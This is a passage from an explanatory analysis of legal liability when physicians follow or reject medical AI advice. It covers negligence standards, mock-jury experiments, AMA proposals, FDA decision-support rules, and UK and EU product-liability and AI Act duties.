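Two checklists set out what researchers should report about cases where AI and physicians disagree. CONSORT-AI (2020), for randomised trials, includes the version of the system, how its output contributed to clinical decisions, and any analysis of its errors, or the reason for not doing one. DECIDE-AI (2022), for early studies in real clinics, includes how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and any significant errors made by the system or its users.

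Neither checklist requires researchers to judge who was right when the clinician and the system differed. Agweyu and colleagues, who followed CONSORT-AI, did so anyway for their 1,000 red alerts. Other trials could have a panel judge a sample of overrides, and follow those patients to see whether they fared worse when the panel faulted the clinician.

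## Legal liability of the clinician who follows or rejects advice

A clinician loses nothing when a panel in a research trial faults them for rejecting an AI system's advice, but can lose money and reputation if an injured patient sues. The court must decide whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful practitioner would have. This differs from judging whether the choice was right, because careful physicians sometimes choose wrongly.

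### What the patient has to prove

Suppose a system flags a possible bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist sees none. The patient did have a bleed and ends up disabled. To win a negligence claim, the patient generally has to prove four things.

1. Duty: the radiologist owed the patient a duty of care. This is rarely in dispute once a physician has taken on a case.
2. Breach: the radiologist fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful practitioner in the same circumstances.
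3. Causation: the patient would have avoided the injury if the radiologist had met that standard.
4. Harm: the patient suffered an injury that a court can compensate.

Most bad decisions never lead to a successful claim, because the decision must have harmed the patient. A physician who carelessly rejects good advice isn't liable if the patient recovers anyway.

A claim can fail on causation even when the clinician was plainly careless. English courts ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If prompt treatment would have prevented disability in only 40 of every 100 such patients, the patient would probably have been disabled anyway, and the claim would normally fail. Like researchers working from old records, the court also cannot observe what would have happened after the other decision.

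Disputes about a system's advice will often turn on breach, and countries differ in how they establish it.

### How courts establish the standard of care

American courts usually leave the decision to a lay jury. Each side hires its own medical experts, and the jurors decide whose account of reasonable practice is more convincing. German judges take a more active part and routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) describe both systems in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They add that both countries once tied the standard of care closely to what physicians customarily do, but now put more weight on what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available.

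English courts start from the Bolam test, under which a physician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. The test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which convulsions severely injured a patient who had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint. Physicians at the time disagreed about whether those precautions were necessary, and the hospital was not liable.

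*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added the requirement that medical opinion supporting a clinician's conduct must have a logical basis. The claim, which concerned a child who died after a failure to intubate, was unsuccessful because the court considered the medical judgment behind that failure reasonable. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) notes that English judges also rely increasingly on clinical guidelines, such as those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). A physician who follows them usually has strong evidence of reasonable practice, while one who departs from them has to explain why.

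The Bolam test allows for disagreement that a panel cannot resolve. For one patient in the MYCIN evaluation, for example, the judges split evenly between penicillin alone and penicillin with a second antibiotic. An English court could well have accepted either prescription.

### The eight cases of Price, Gerke and Cohen

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how American law would probably treat physicians who follow or reject a system's advice. They reasoned from general principles because there was essentially no case law on medical AI, as AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports. In their example, a system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or nonstandard, and right or wrong for her, and her physician may follow the advice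 or reject it and give the other dose.

| Case | Advice | Right for her? | Physician | Injury? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| 2 | Standard | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Standard | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| 4 | Standard | No | Rejects | No | No |
| 5 | Nonstandard | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| 6 | Nonstandard | Yes | Rejects | Yes | No |
| 7 | Nonstandard | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
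| 8 | Nonstandard | No | Rejects | No | No |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight cases, and the physician is probably liable in two of them, cases 2 and 7. In both, the physician gave the nonstandard dose. The system's recommendation does not affect whether the physician is liable.

In Case 6, the system correctly recommends a nonstandard dose, the physician gives the usual one, and the patient is injured as a result but has no claim against the physician under this rule. Suppose the system recommends nonstandard doses for 100 women and is right about 90 of them. A physician who always follows the advice injures 10 women and is liable to all of them, while one who always rejects it injures 90 and is liable to none. Even if the system were right about 99 of the 100, rejecting its advice would still expose the physician to less liability.

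Judges and jurors are not well placed to decide which dose is better, and a rule based on custom gives them a predictable test that limits the influence of a judge's own biases. It also deters physicians from trying untested ideas on patients. But, as Berz points out, a physician who innovates risks liability even if the innovation does more good than harm on average.

According to MedTech Dive, Price and colleagues noted that physicians might respond by using AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. This would remove most of the benefit of a system that is better than customary care.

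They also expected the law to change as physicians came to rely on AI. HealthExec quotes their prediction that physicians would be able to cite a system's advice in their defence well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it. One reason is that American courts generally protect a physician who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Once enough physicians follow such advice, that rule would protect them in case 7, and it would still protect those who keep to the older practice in case 6.

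### Asking potential jurors and German physicians

An experiment with potential jurors gave quite different results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Higher scores meant less reason to hold the physician liable.

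Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely on medical experts. The lay participants imagined being jurors, and the physicians imagined being the expert in the case. All of them learned that the treatment had caused the harm, so they judged only whether the decision was reasonable.

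| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected standard advice. That physician had gone against both customary practice and the system's advice, and would also be liable in Price and colleagues' table. Among German adults, however, this rating was not significantly lower than the ratings for the two physicians who received nonstandard advice.

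On Price and colleagues' reading, a physician who accepts nonstandard advice risks liability and one who rejects it is safe. Yet participants judged these two physicians, shown in the two middle rows, about equally reasonable. Both teams had decided beforehand to disregard any difference smaller than half a standard deviation, which is 0.7 to 0.9 points on this scale. In 2020 the physician who accepted the nonstandard advice scored 0.54 points higher, which was statistically significant but within that limit. Because the sample of German physicians was small, the true difference there could be as large as 0.75 points in favour of accepting, or 0.2 in favour of rejecting.

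In 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the system had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87, also a difference of 1.22. The standard dose was rated 0.68 points higher than the nonstandard dose, both when the system had recommended the dose given and when it had not. The next table shows the average effects of the system's recommendation and of the standard dose for each group.

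| | Gain from the system's support | Gain from giving the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| German adults | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The system's support affected judgments of physicians more than custom did in every group except the German adults. If people judged physicians as Price and colleagues' table describes, the effects in the first column would be zero. Among Americans, however, the effect of the system's support in 2023 was about a third of its 2020 size. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as evidence that the pattern is stable over time. The four ratings are in the same order, but the differences between them are much smaller. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Both teams also excluded many participants, mostly for failing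 attention or comprehension checks, and the second study excluded nearly half of its Americans.

German physicians were more lenient than the American laypeople, scoring the decisions about 0.7 points higher. They also rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice (the article misprints 6.07 as 60.07). This suggests that a system in which experts decide won't necessarily punish a physician for following unusual advice. However, the physicians came from four academic hospitals and may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of the experts German judges appoint.

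Hindsight may explain part of the effect. Because the patient was always harmed, accepted advice always turned out to be bad and rejected advice always turned out to be good. Participants may have blamed the physician who rejected the advice for ignoring a warning that proved correct. Jurors in a real trial would have the same hindsight, so this doesn't make the result less realistic, but the ratings don't measure how people judge overrides in general.

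The experiments also left out most of a trial, including expert testimony, lawyers' questioning of the experts, and discussion among the participants. Participants in all four samples read about one cancer patient and one drug. They rated how reasonable the decision was instead of reaching a verdict, and all but one of the average ratings were on the reasonable side of the scale's midpoint.

### Radiologists who miss what the system flags

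In June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

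In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the system had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" because the radiologist is more likely to lose for the same mistake.

An AI system that makes the same mistake as the radiologist may help the defence a little. When both had missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That was about six percentage points fewer than in the version without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants also learned how often the system wrongly called a scan normal, only a third sided with the patient, perhaps because they realised that such bleeds are hard to see.

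Bernstein says that participants who learned about the system's errors were also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. The share of flags that are false is the important figure for these radiologists. A jury sees one flag that proved correct, but not the patients for whom a physician rightly dismissed the same kind of warning, because those patients have no reason to sue. For example, most of the flags that Wong and colleagues examined from version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model were false. A juror who doesn't know this may think that a physician who dismissed a flag ignored a reliable alarm.

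In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested another way to reduce the penalty. They used the same invented brain case as before, according to Penn State. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a case in which the system correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist concluded that there was none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. Half of the 282 participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the system's result already available. The rest were told that the radiologist had read it first without the system's result and then again with it.

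After one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two, a difference of about 22 percentage points with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 33. The figure for two readings is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when nobody mentioned AI. The second reading may therefore remove most of the penalty, though comparing across experiments is only a rough guide.

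The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice, so participants were evidently judging how carefully the radiologist had worked. The experiment can't show whether they valued the extra reading itself or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the system's. The second explanation would fit the advice of Xu and colleagues that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis first. Reading every scan twice takes time that a busy department may not have, and AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the system misses the abnormality too.

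Das's summary of an Axios report, *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*, has a headline that is broader than the evidence. The radiologists in these mock trials disagreed with a system that was right, and a patient was harmed as a result. When a radiologist is right to disagree, there is normally no injury and therefore no trial.

Whether this suspicion of physicians is fair depends on the system. Clinicians in the study of ear images were usually wrong when they rejected the system's answer, so a juror would have had good reason to doubt them. But reviewers considered most overrides of drug allergy warnings appropriate. Jurors who hear only that "the AI" disagreed cannot tell these situations apart.

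### Does a better system create a duty to follow it?

Berz argues that under English law a system's accuracy alone does not create a duty to follow its advice, so a clinician who rejects advice from a system more accurate than the average physician is not necessarily negligent. Her article covers trained predictors and diagnostic tools, but not generative models.

Her first reason is that negligence concerns a particular decision. To show that a physician should have deferred to the system, a patient would have to show that the system's superiority over that physician was decisive in the patient's own case. A system that outperforms the average doctor may be no better than an experienced specialist. English judges have also been reluctant to treat statistics about a population as proof of what happened to one person.

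She also argues that physicians need grounds to trust a recommendation. They can prescribe a drug without knowing every detail of the trials, because regulators have held it to clear standards of safety and effectiveness. Approval of an AI system offers much less assurance, and physicians can rarely find out whether its training data resemble their own patients. A system may also improve care on average while performing worse for people with rare conditions or for ethnic minorities, and a general duty to follow it would disadvantage those patients.

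Berz argues that a duty can arise if regulators have approved the system and a body such as NICE has endorsed it for that use. Physicians must also know its scope and limits beforehand and be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made a particular recommendation. A physician who then rejects the advice should have to give a reason. It would be enough that the patient differs from those for whom the system was designed, or that the physician has evidence of bias in its training data, but not that the physician feels a general unease. This distinction is much like the one between Meehl's broken leg and a vague clinical impression.

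The argument's comparison with "this doctor" fits awkwardly with the rule, which Berz herself sets out, that courts hold physicians to the standard of an ordinary skilled practitioner. An outstanding radiologist could reasonably say that the system is no better than she is, but a below-average radiologist, who has the most to gain from following the system, could not use his own lack of skill as a defence.

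The comparison with drugs also depends on how well researchers have tested a system. Physicians routinely follow trial results without knowing which of their patients will benefit. If several randomised trials had shown that patients live longer when physicians act on a particular warning, it would be hard to explain why those averages should count for less than a drug's. Under the Bolitho test, a court could then find that a practice of ignoring the warning had no logical basis. Berz notes that courts have already questioned physicians for not using available diagnostic technology when the possible harm was serious. Her conclusion is therefore convincing for most systems now in use, but may not remain so.

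The requirement that physicians understand each recommendation has a different weakness, which is that it assumes explanations help them decide when to trust a system. Experiments give only mixed support for this. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one. Berz acknowledges that explanations can overwhelm or mislead physicians. A recommendation with a clear explanation would meet her requirement even if the explanation made a bad decision more likely.

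Following advice can also be negligent. Berz imagines a clinician who orders no further tests because the system they rely on fails to flag a brain tumour. If a body such as NICE has recommended the system, relying on it is reasonable at first sight, but not if the patient's symptoms or other results contradict its output, or if the system was never meant for that kind of patient. When a mistake could be fatal and the system gives no intelligible reason for its answer, the clinician may have to confirm the answer by conventional means.

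Physicians who depart from advice, or follow it against other evidence, will need records. English courts sometimes hold missing evidence against the party that had a duty to keep it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, an employer had failed to measure noise at work as the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. Berz suggests that judges could treat a hospital the same way if it fails to keep a system's output or any note of how the physician weighed it. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Patients may sue years after treatment, so a physician would be unwise to rely on the logs alone.

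### Few cases have reached a decision

Courts have barely begun to test these arguments. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the case law on AI in health care as sparse, with few injury claims leading to a judge's written opinion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two American rulings from 2026, one concerning a navigation system for sinus surgery and the other an insurer's algorithm for deciding on coverage. In both, the judges ruled on which documents a company had to disclose and did not decide whether anyone had been at fault.

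Even a growing number of lawsuits may produce few precedents. Most claims against radiologists never go to trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* A settlement doesn't establish what the law requires of other physicians. Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors' attitudes still matter, because both sides settle for an amount that reflects what they think a jury would do.

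In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has warned that existing law allows courts to hold doctors fully liable for an AI system's mistakes. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026) gives two of the Society's examples: a system that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and one that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin. The Society wants developers to share the liability, which would benefit its members, and its warning concerns what courts could decide, not judgments already made against doctors. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

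### Defensive medicine

An AI flag on the record gives physicians a new reason to practice defensive medicine, ordering a test or treatment mainly to avoid a lawsuit, and they may do so before courts settle who is liable. Psychiatrists and other physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position when their assessment differs from a system's. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could find a rejected flag years later.

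The formula for the decision threshold, *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*), shows how this fear could change care. A physician who is afraid of a lawsuit after a missed case adds a personal cost, *L*, to the benefit of a needed treatment (*B*), while the harm of a needless one (*H*) stays the same. The threshold becomes

*t* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B* + *L*).

If *B* is nine times *H* and *L* is ten times *H*, the threshold drops from 10% to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. The physician would then also treat patients with a risk between 5% and 10%, for whom treatment does more harm than good on average. Needless tests seldom lead to lawsuits, so physicians face little legal pressure to do less.

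Fear of liability could have the opposite effect when the advice is nonstandard. Physicians who believe that the law works as Price and colleagues described may reject such advice even when they think it is right, although the experiments suggest that jurors would be more understanding than these physicians expect.

The safest decision for the patient may still be the safest for the physician. Tobia and colleagues stress that legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed as well as on how a jury would judge the physician afterwards. Suppose a system gives standard advice that the physician has good reason to think is wrong for a certain kind of patient. Following the advice would injure 30 of 100 such patients, and rejecting it would injure 5. If juries sided with 20% of the injured patients when the physician followed the advice and 60% when the physician rejected it, rejecting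 it would still lead to fewer successful claims, 3 instead of 6.

None of these experiments measured what physicians do when they fear a lawsuit, so nobody knows how much defensive medicine AI will cause. It would not always be harmful. The reviewers in the Kenyan trial faulted nearly all the clinicians' rejections of red alerts, so some legal pressure to follow those alerts might have improved care. But the same pressure to follow a sepsis system whose flags are mostly false would lead physicians to give antibiotics to many people who don't need them.

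## Responsibility of developers, hospitals and regulators

A physician who gets bad advice from an AI system usually did not write the software and may have had no say in whether to use it. Suppose a hospital requires its physicians to use a dosing system when they prescribe antibiotics. A 70-year-old woman arrives on Monday with a severe infection, and a blood test shows that her kidneys are working normally. By Wednesday they are failing. A new test shows this, but a fault in the link between the laboratory's computer and the dosing system blocks the result. The system therefore uses Monday's result and recommends a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the body removes through the kidneys. The screen doesn't show how old the result is. The physician follows the recommendation, the drug builds up in the woman's blood, and she permanently loses most of her hearing.

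The developer could have made the software show the date of the result, or withhold its advice when the result was out of date. The hospital could have tested the link. The physician could have opened the laboratory's own record and seen Wednesday's result. The woman's lawyer will probably look first at the physician, who signed the prescription.

### What American physicians want

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, giving each distinct duties (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to keep clinical AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

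The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which a customer promises to repay the vendor's losses from a lawsuit (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). If a patient won $1 million from the developer, the hospital might have to reimburse it, even if the court blamed only the software. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), argues that broad disclaimers, which suited software that scheduled appointments, do not suit software that writes a suicide risk assessment.

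Earlier in October, the AMA published separate, nonbinding guidance on AI agents that perform clinical tasks. According to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the guidance ties accountability to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the physician in the gentamicin case had authority over the prescription, but no control over the faulty link and no reason to know about it.

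The AMA went further in November, when its House of Delegates voted to seek new laws. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes the main demands:

- protection for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- liability for hospitals, insurers or vendors when they require physicians to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error
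- a duty on AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance

The American Medical Association's new policy would protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

In one of the AMA's examples, which is close to the gentamicin case, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to check what went into it. That is a strong reason not to blame the physician. But the physician treating the woman could have checked in perhaps half a minute, and it isn't obvious that using a system "as intended" excuses a failure to look at a patient's latest results. Whether it does should depend on what the hospital told its staff. If it told them that the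 system always uses the latest result, trusting it was reasonable.

Legal protection for physicians who decline AI advice is harder to defend if it is unconditional. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult found nearly all the outright rejections of red alerts unjustified. If the law protected every rejection, patients harmed by a careless one would have no claim against the physician, and might have none against anyone else, since the developer's advice was right. A narrower law could protect only physicians who gave a sensible reason when they rejected the advice.

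The AMA's positions are also in some tension, because it wants physicians to keep the final say over treatment but carry less of the liability for it. These positions are compatible if physicians answer for what they could see and judge and others answer for faults hidden from physicians, but not if physicians can overrule good advice without answering for the result.

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents the physicians its proposals would protect, though it says the proposals would protect patients too. Its members' concern about liability is real. In the AMA's survey, reported in *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would build their trust in AI. The survey found that 81% used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, but the most common uses were summarising research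 and writing notes, so the share relying on it for treatment decisions may be far lower. It also found that 85% wanted to be involved in decisions about which AI tools to adopt. A physician who must use the hospital's chosen system may not have been involved in choosing it.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform, arguing that the opaque design of many systems makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Neither position deals well with the gentamicin case, in which the software worked as designed. The fault was in the hospital's own network, which the developer may not have been able to access.

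### A licence that left decisions to physicians

A developer's contract may be its best defence against liability. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court considered a wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

The reasoning makes sense for some errors. If a tool reports a normal result and the patient has obvious symptoms, a physician is well placed to notice the conflict, and the clinic knows from the licence that this is the physician's job. The reasoning makes much less sense for the gentamicin case, because a promise that physicians will make the final decision does not help them make it well if the software hides the age of the data.

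The ruling could also discourage developers from adding a date check. Such a clause costs almost nothing to write, while a date check costs money to add and test, so developers have less reason to pay for the check if the clause works everywhere. But an Alabama decision does not bind other states' courts. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The article cites no rulings, so it is unclear how far this applies to medicine.

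Hospitals can negotiate their contracts with AI developers. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from the malpractice insurance programme NSO, advises customers to use the buyer's market to obtain monitoring data, indemnification by the developer, adequate insurance, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. A large hospital group might get all of these, but a clinic with three physicians probably has to accept the standard terms. That is the best argument for setting some of the terms by law.

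### When the FDA regulates decision support

The FDA can require evidence before a product reaches patients, but only if the product counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
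3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The physician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation matters because it takes the place of FDA review. If a system shows that it based a dose on the patient's weight, kidney function and a named guideline, the physician can catch a mistake in any of them. If it gives only the dose, someone else has to establish beforehand that its doses are safe.

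The FDA has therefore advised developers to show physicians the data behind a recommendation, including missing or unexpected values. The dosing system in the example does not show the date of the kidney test with its recommendation. Its developer would have trouble arguing that physicians can review the basis for the recommendation, so the system may well be a device that needs FDA authorisation.

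This safeguard relies heavily on how physicians use the information. They may misjudge it, as many did when they checked CORA's sources in the study by Chanda and colleagues. In an emergency, a physician may have no time to inspect it. Partly for that reason, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it warns of a condition such as sepsis. Yet version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model reached hospitals as decision support without FDA clearance, leaving only the hospitals to oversee it, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

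The 2022 guidance also generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could cover a dosing system that showed all its inputs, since there may be only one suitable dose for a given patient. The statute has not changed, and the FDA could reverse its enforcement policy.

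Under the new policy, developers no longer have to invent poor alternatives just to make a list. It also lets more systems reach hospitals without an FDA review, so hospitals and physicians have to do more of the checking. Bettelheim reports that the agency is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, but such a framework would not cover health care software that isn't a device.

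The AMA has proposed billing codes that would let hospitals charge for analyses an algorithm produces without a physician's involvement. According to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, a tool could qualify for a code and still need FDA clearance before anyone may lawfully market it.

FDA review can make it harder for a patient to sue a device's maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, blocks many state-law claims against the maker. Most AI devices go through a less demanding process that usually doesn't block such claims.

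### Britain's liability sink

The Medical Protection Society published its own call for reform in June 2026. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its argument that clinicians risk a claim whether they reject or follow AI advice. If they reject sound advice and the patient is harmed, they could face a negligence claim. If they follow bad advice, they risk becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, despite having little control over how the system reached its conclusion.

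Physicians do face this bind, but it is less severe under English law than the argument implies. A physician who follows plausible advice about a patient with no contrary signs has a good defence. In an NHS hospital, the trust that employs the physician normally pays the damages. The physician may still face a complaint to the medical regulator and years of worry.

Someone injured by a defective product in Britain can claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving that the manufacturer was careless, a rule called strict liability. It is unclear whether software counts as a "product". Medical Protection cites case law that it does not, while Phillips thinks the question is not entirely settled. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, plans to review this area of law.

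The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a similar view in a consultation draft in early 2026. The taskforce is a group of legal experts that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. It concluded that strict liability covers AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially does not cover AI supplied on its own. It planned to issue its final statement in July.

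Under this distinction, if the dosing software had come inside an infusion pump, the woman who lost her hearing could claim against the pump's manufacturer without proving negligence. Because the software runs on the hospital's computers, she has to prove that somebody was negligent. The software, the missing date and the injury are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why her rights should differ.

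The taskforce defends negligence law because it is flexible. A court can examine everyone who built, sold, installed and used a system, and decide what each should have done. Phillips argues that someone on a hospital's purchasing team must owe patients and doctors a duty to assess a system, understand it and keep monitoring it. A court could then blame both a hospital that deployed a system carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its performance.

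That would probably produce a fair answer in the gentamicin case, but only after an expensive lawsuit. Until courts decide such cases, neither the hospital nor the developer knows what standard it has to meet. Phillips also warns that a developer may be abroad or insolvent when a patient tries to sue.

### Strict liability for software in the European Union

In a survey published by the World Health Organization's European office in November 2025, only four countries reported having standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an error, according to *AI liability* in Becker's Hospital Review. EU Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied on its own. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service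 after that date.

Under the directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking account of its foreseeable use and its effects in combination with other products. A hospital dosing system depends on laboratory data, which sometimes arrive late. The patient could therefore argue that a safe system would have checked the date of the data, even though it was the hospital's link that failed.

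Proof would still be difficult if only the developer knew how the software worked. The directive therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the patient shows that her claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only need to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, for example with logs that show the software received the correct result.

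Two other rules would change the outcome of a case like the one in Alabama. A developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. It also cannot reduce what it owes her because someone else, such as the physician, contributed to the harm. It can only try to recover part of the money afterwards from whoever else contributed.

The directive does not make hospitals or physicians strictly liable for the care they provide. If the software was safe enough and the hospital's link alone caused the harm, the woman would have to rely on national law, which usually requires her to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

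### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent injuries and does not itself compensate patients. It treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Developers must design such a system so that a person can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Cognizant notes. Hospitals must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. Where a hospital controls the data that enter a system, it must ensure they are relevant to the system's purpose.

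In the gentamicin case, the physician had the authority to reject the dose but lacked the information to see why it was wrong. A developer that hides the age of a laboratory result makes oversight harder, and a hospital that lets outdated results into the system has arguably breached its duty regarding data. A signature on the prescription would not show that anyone had effectively overseen the recommendation.

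These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the existing EU rules for medical devices still apply, and the new product liability law will give developers a financial reason to act sooner.

### Who can prevent, insure and pay

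These laws divide the cost of the same injury very differently. The table compares the parties in the gentamicin case.

| | How they could have prevented it | Insurance | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Show the date, or withhold advice based on old results | Can spread the cost over many hospitals | EU: a defect. Britain: negligence, for software on its own. US: depends on the state and perhaps the licence |
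| Hospital | Test the link and monitor the age of results | Already insures against negligent care | Usually negligence |
| Physician | Open the laboratory record | Malpractice cover, often through the employer | Negligence |
| FDA or other regulator | Require a date check before sale | None for this purpose | Patients can rarely sue |

The developer can often prevent such errors with the least work. Suppose 200 hospitals each use the system for 20,000 recommendations a year. If physicians spent half a minute checking the laboratory record each time, the checks would take about 33,000 hours a year in total. The developer could add a date to the screen once for all the hospitals. But it can't repair each hospital's network, so the hospital also needs a reason to keep its link working.

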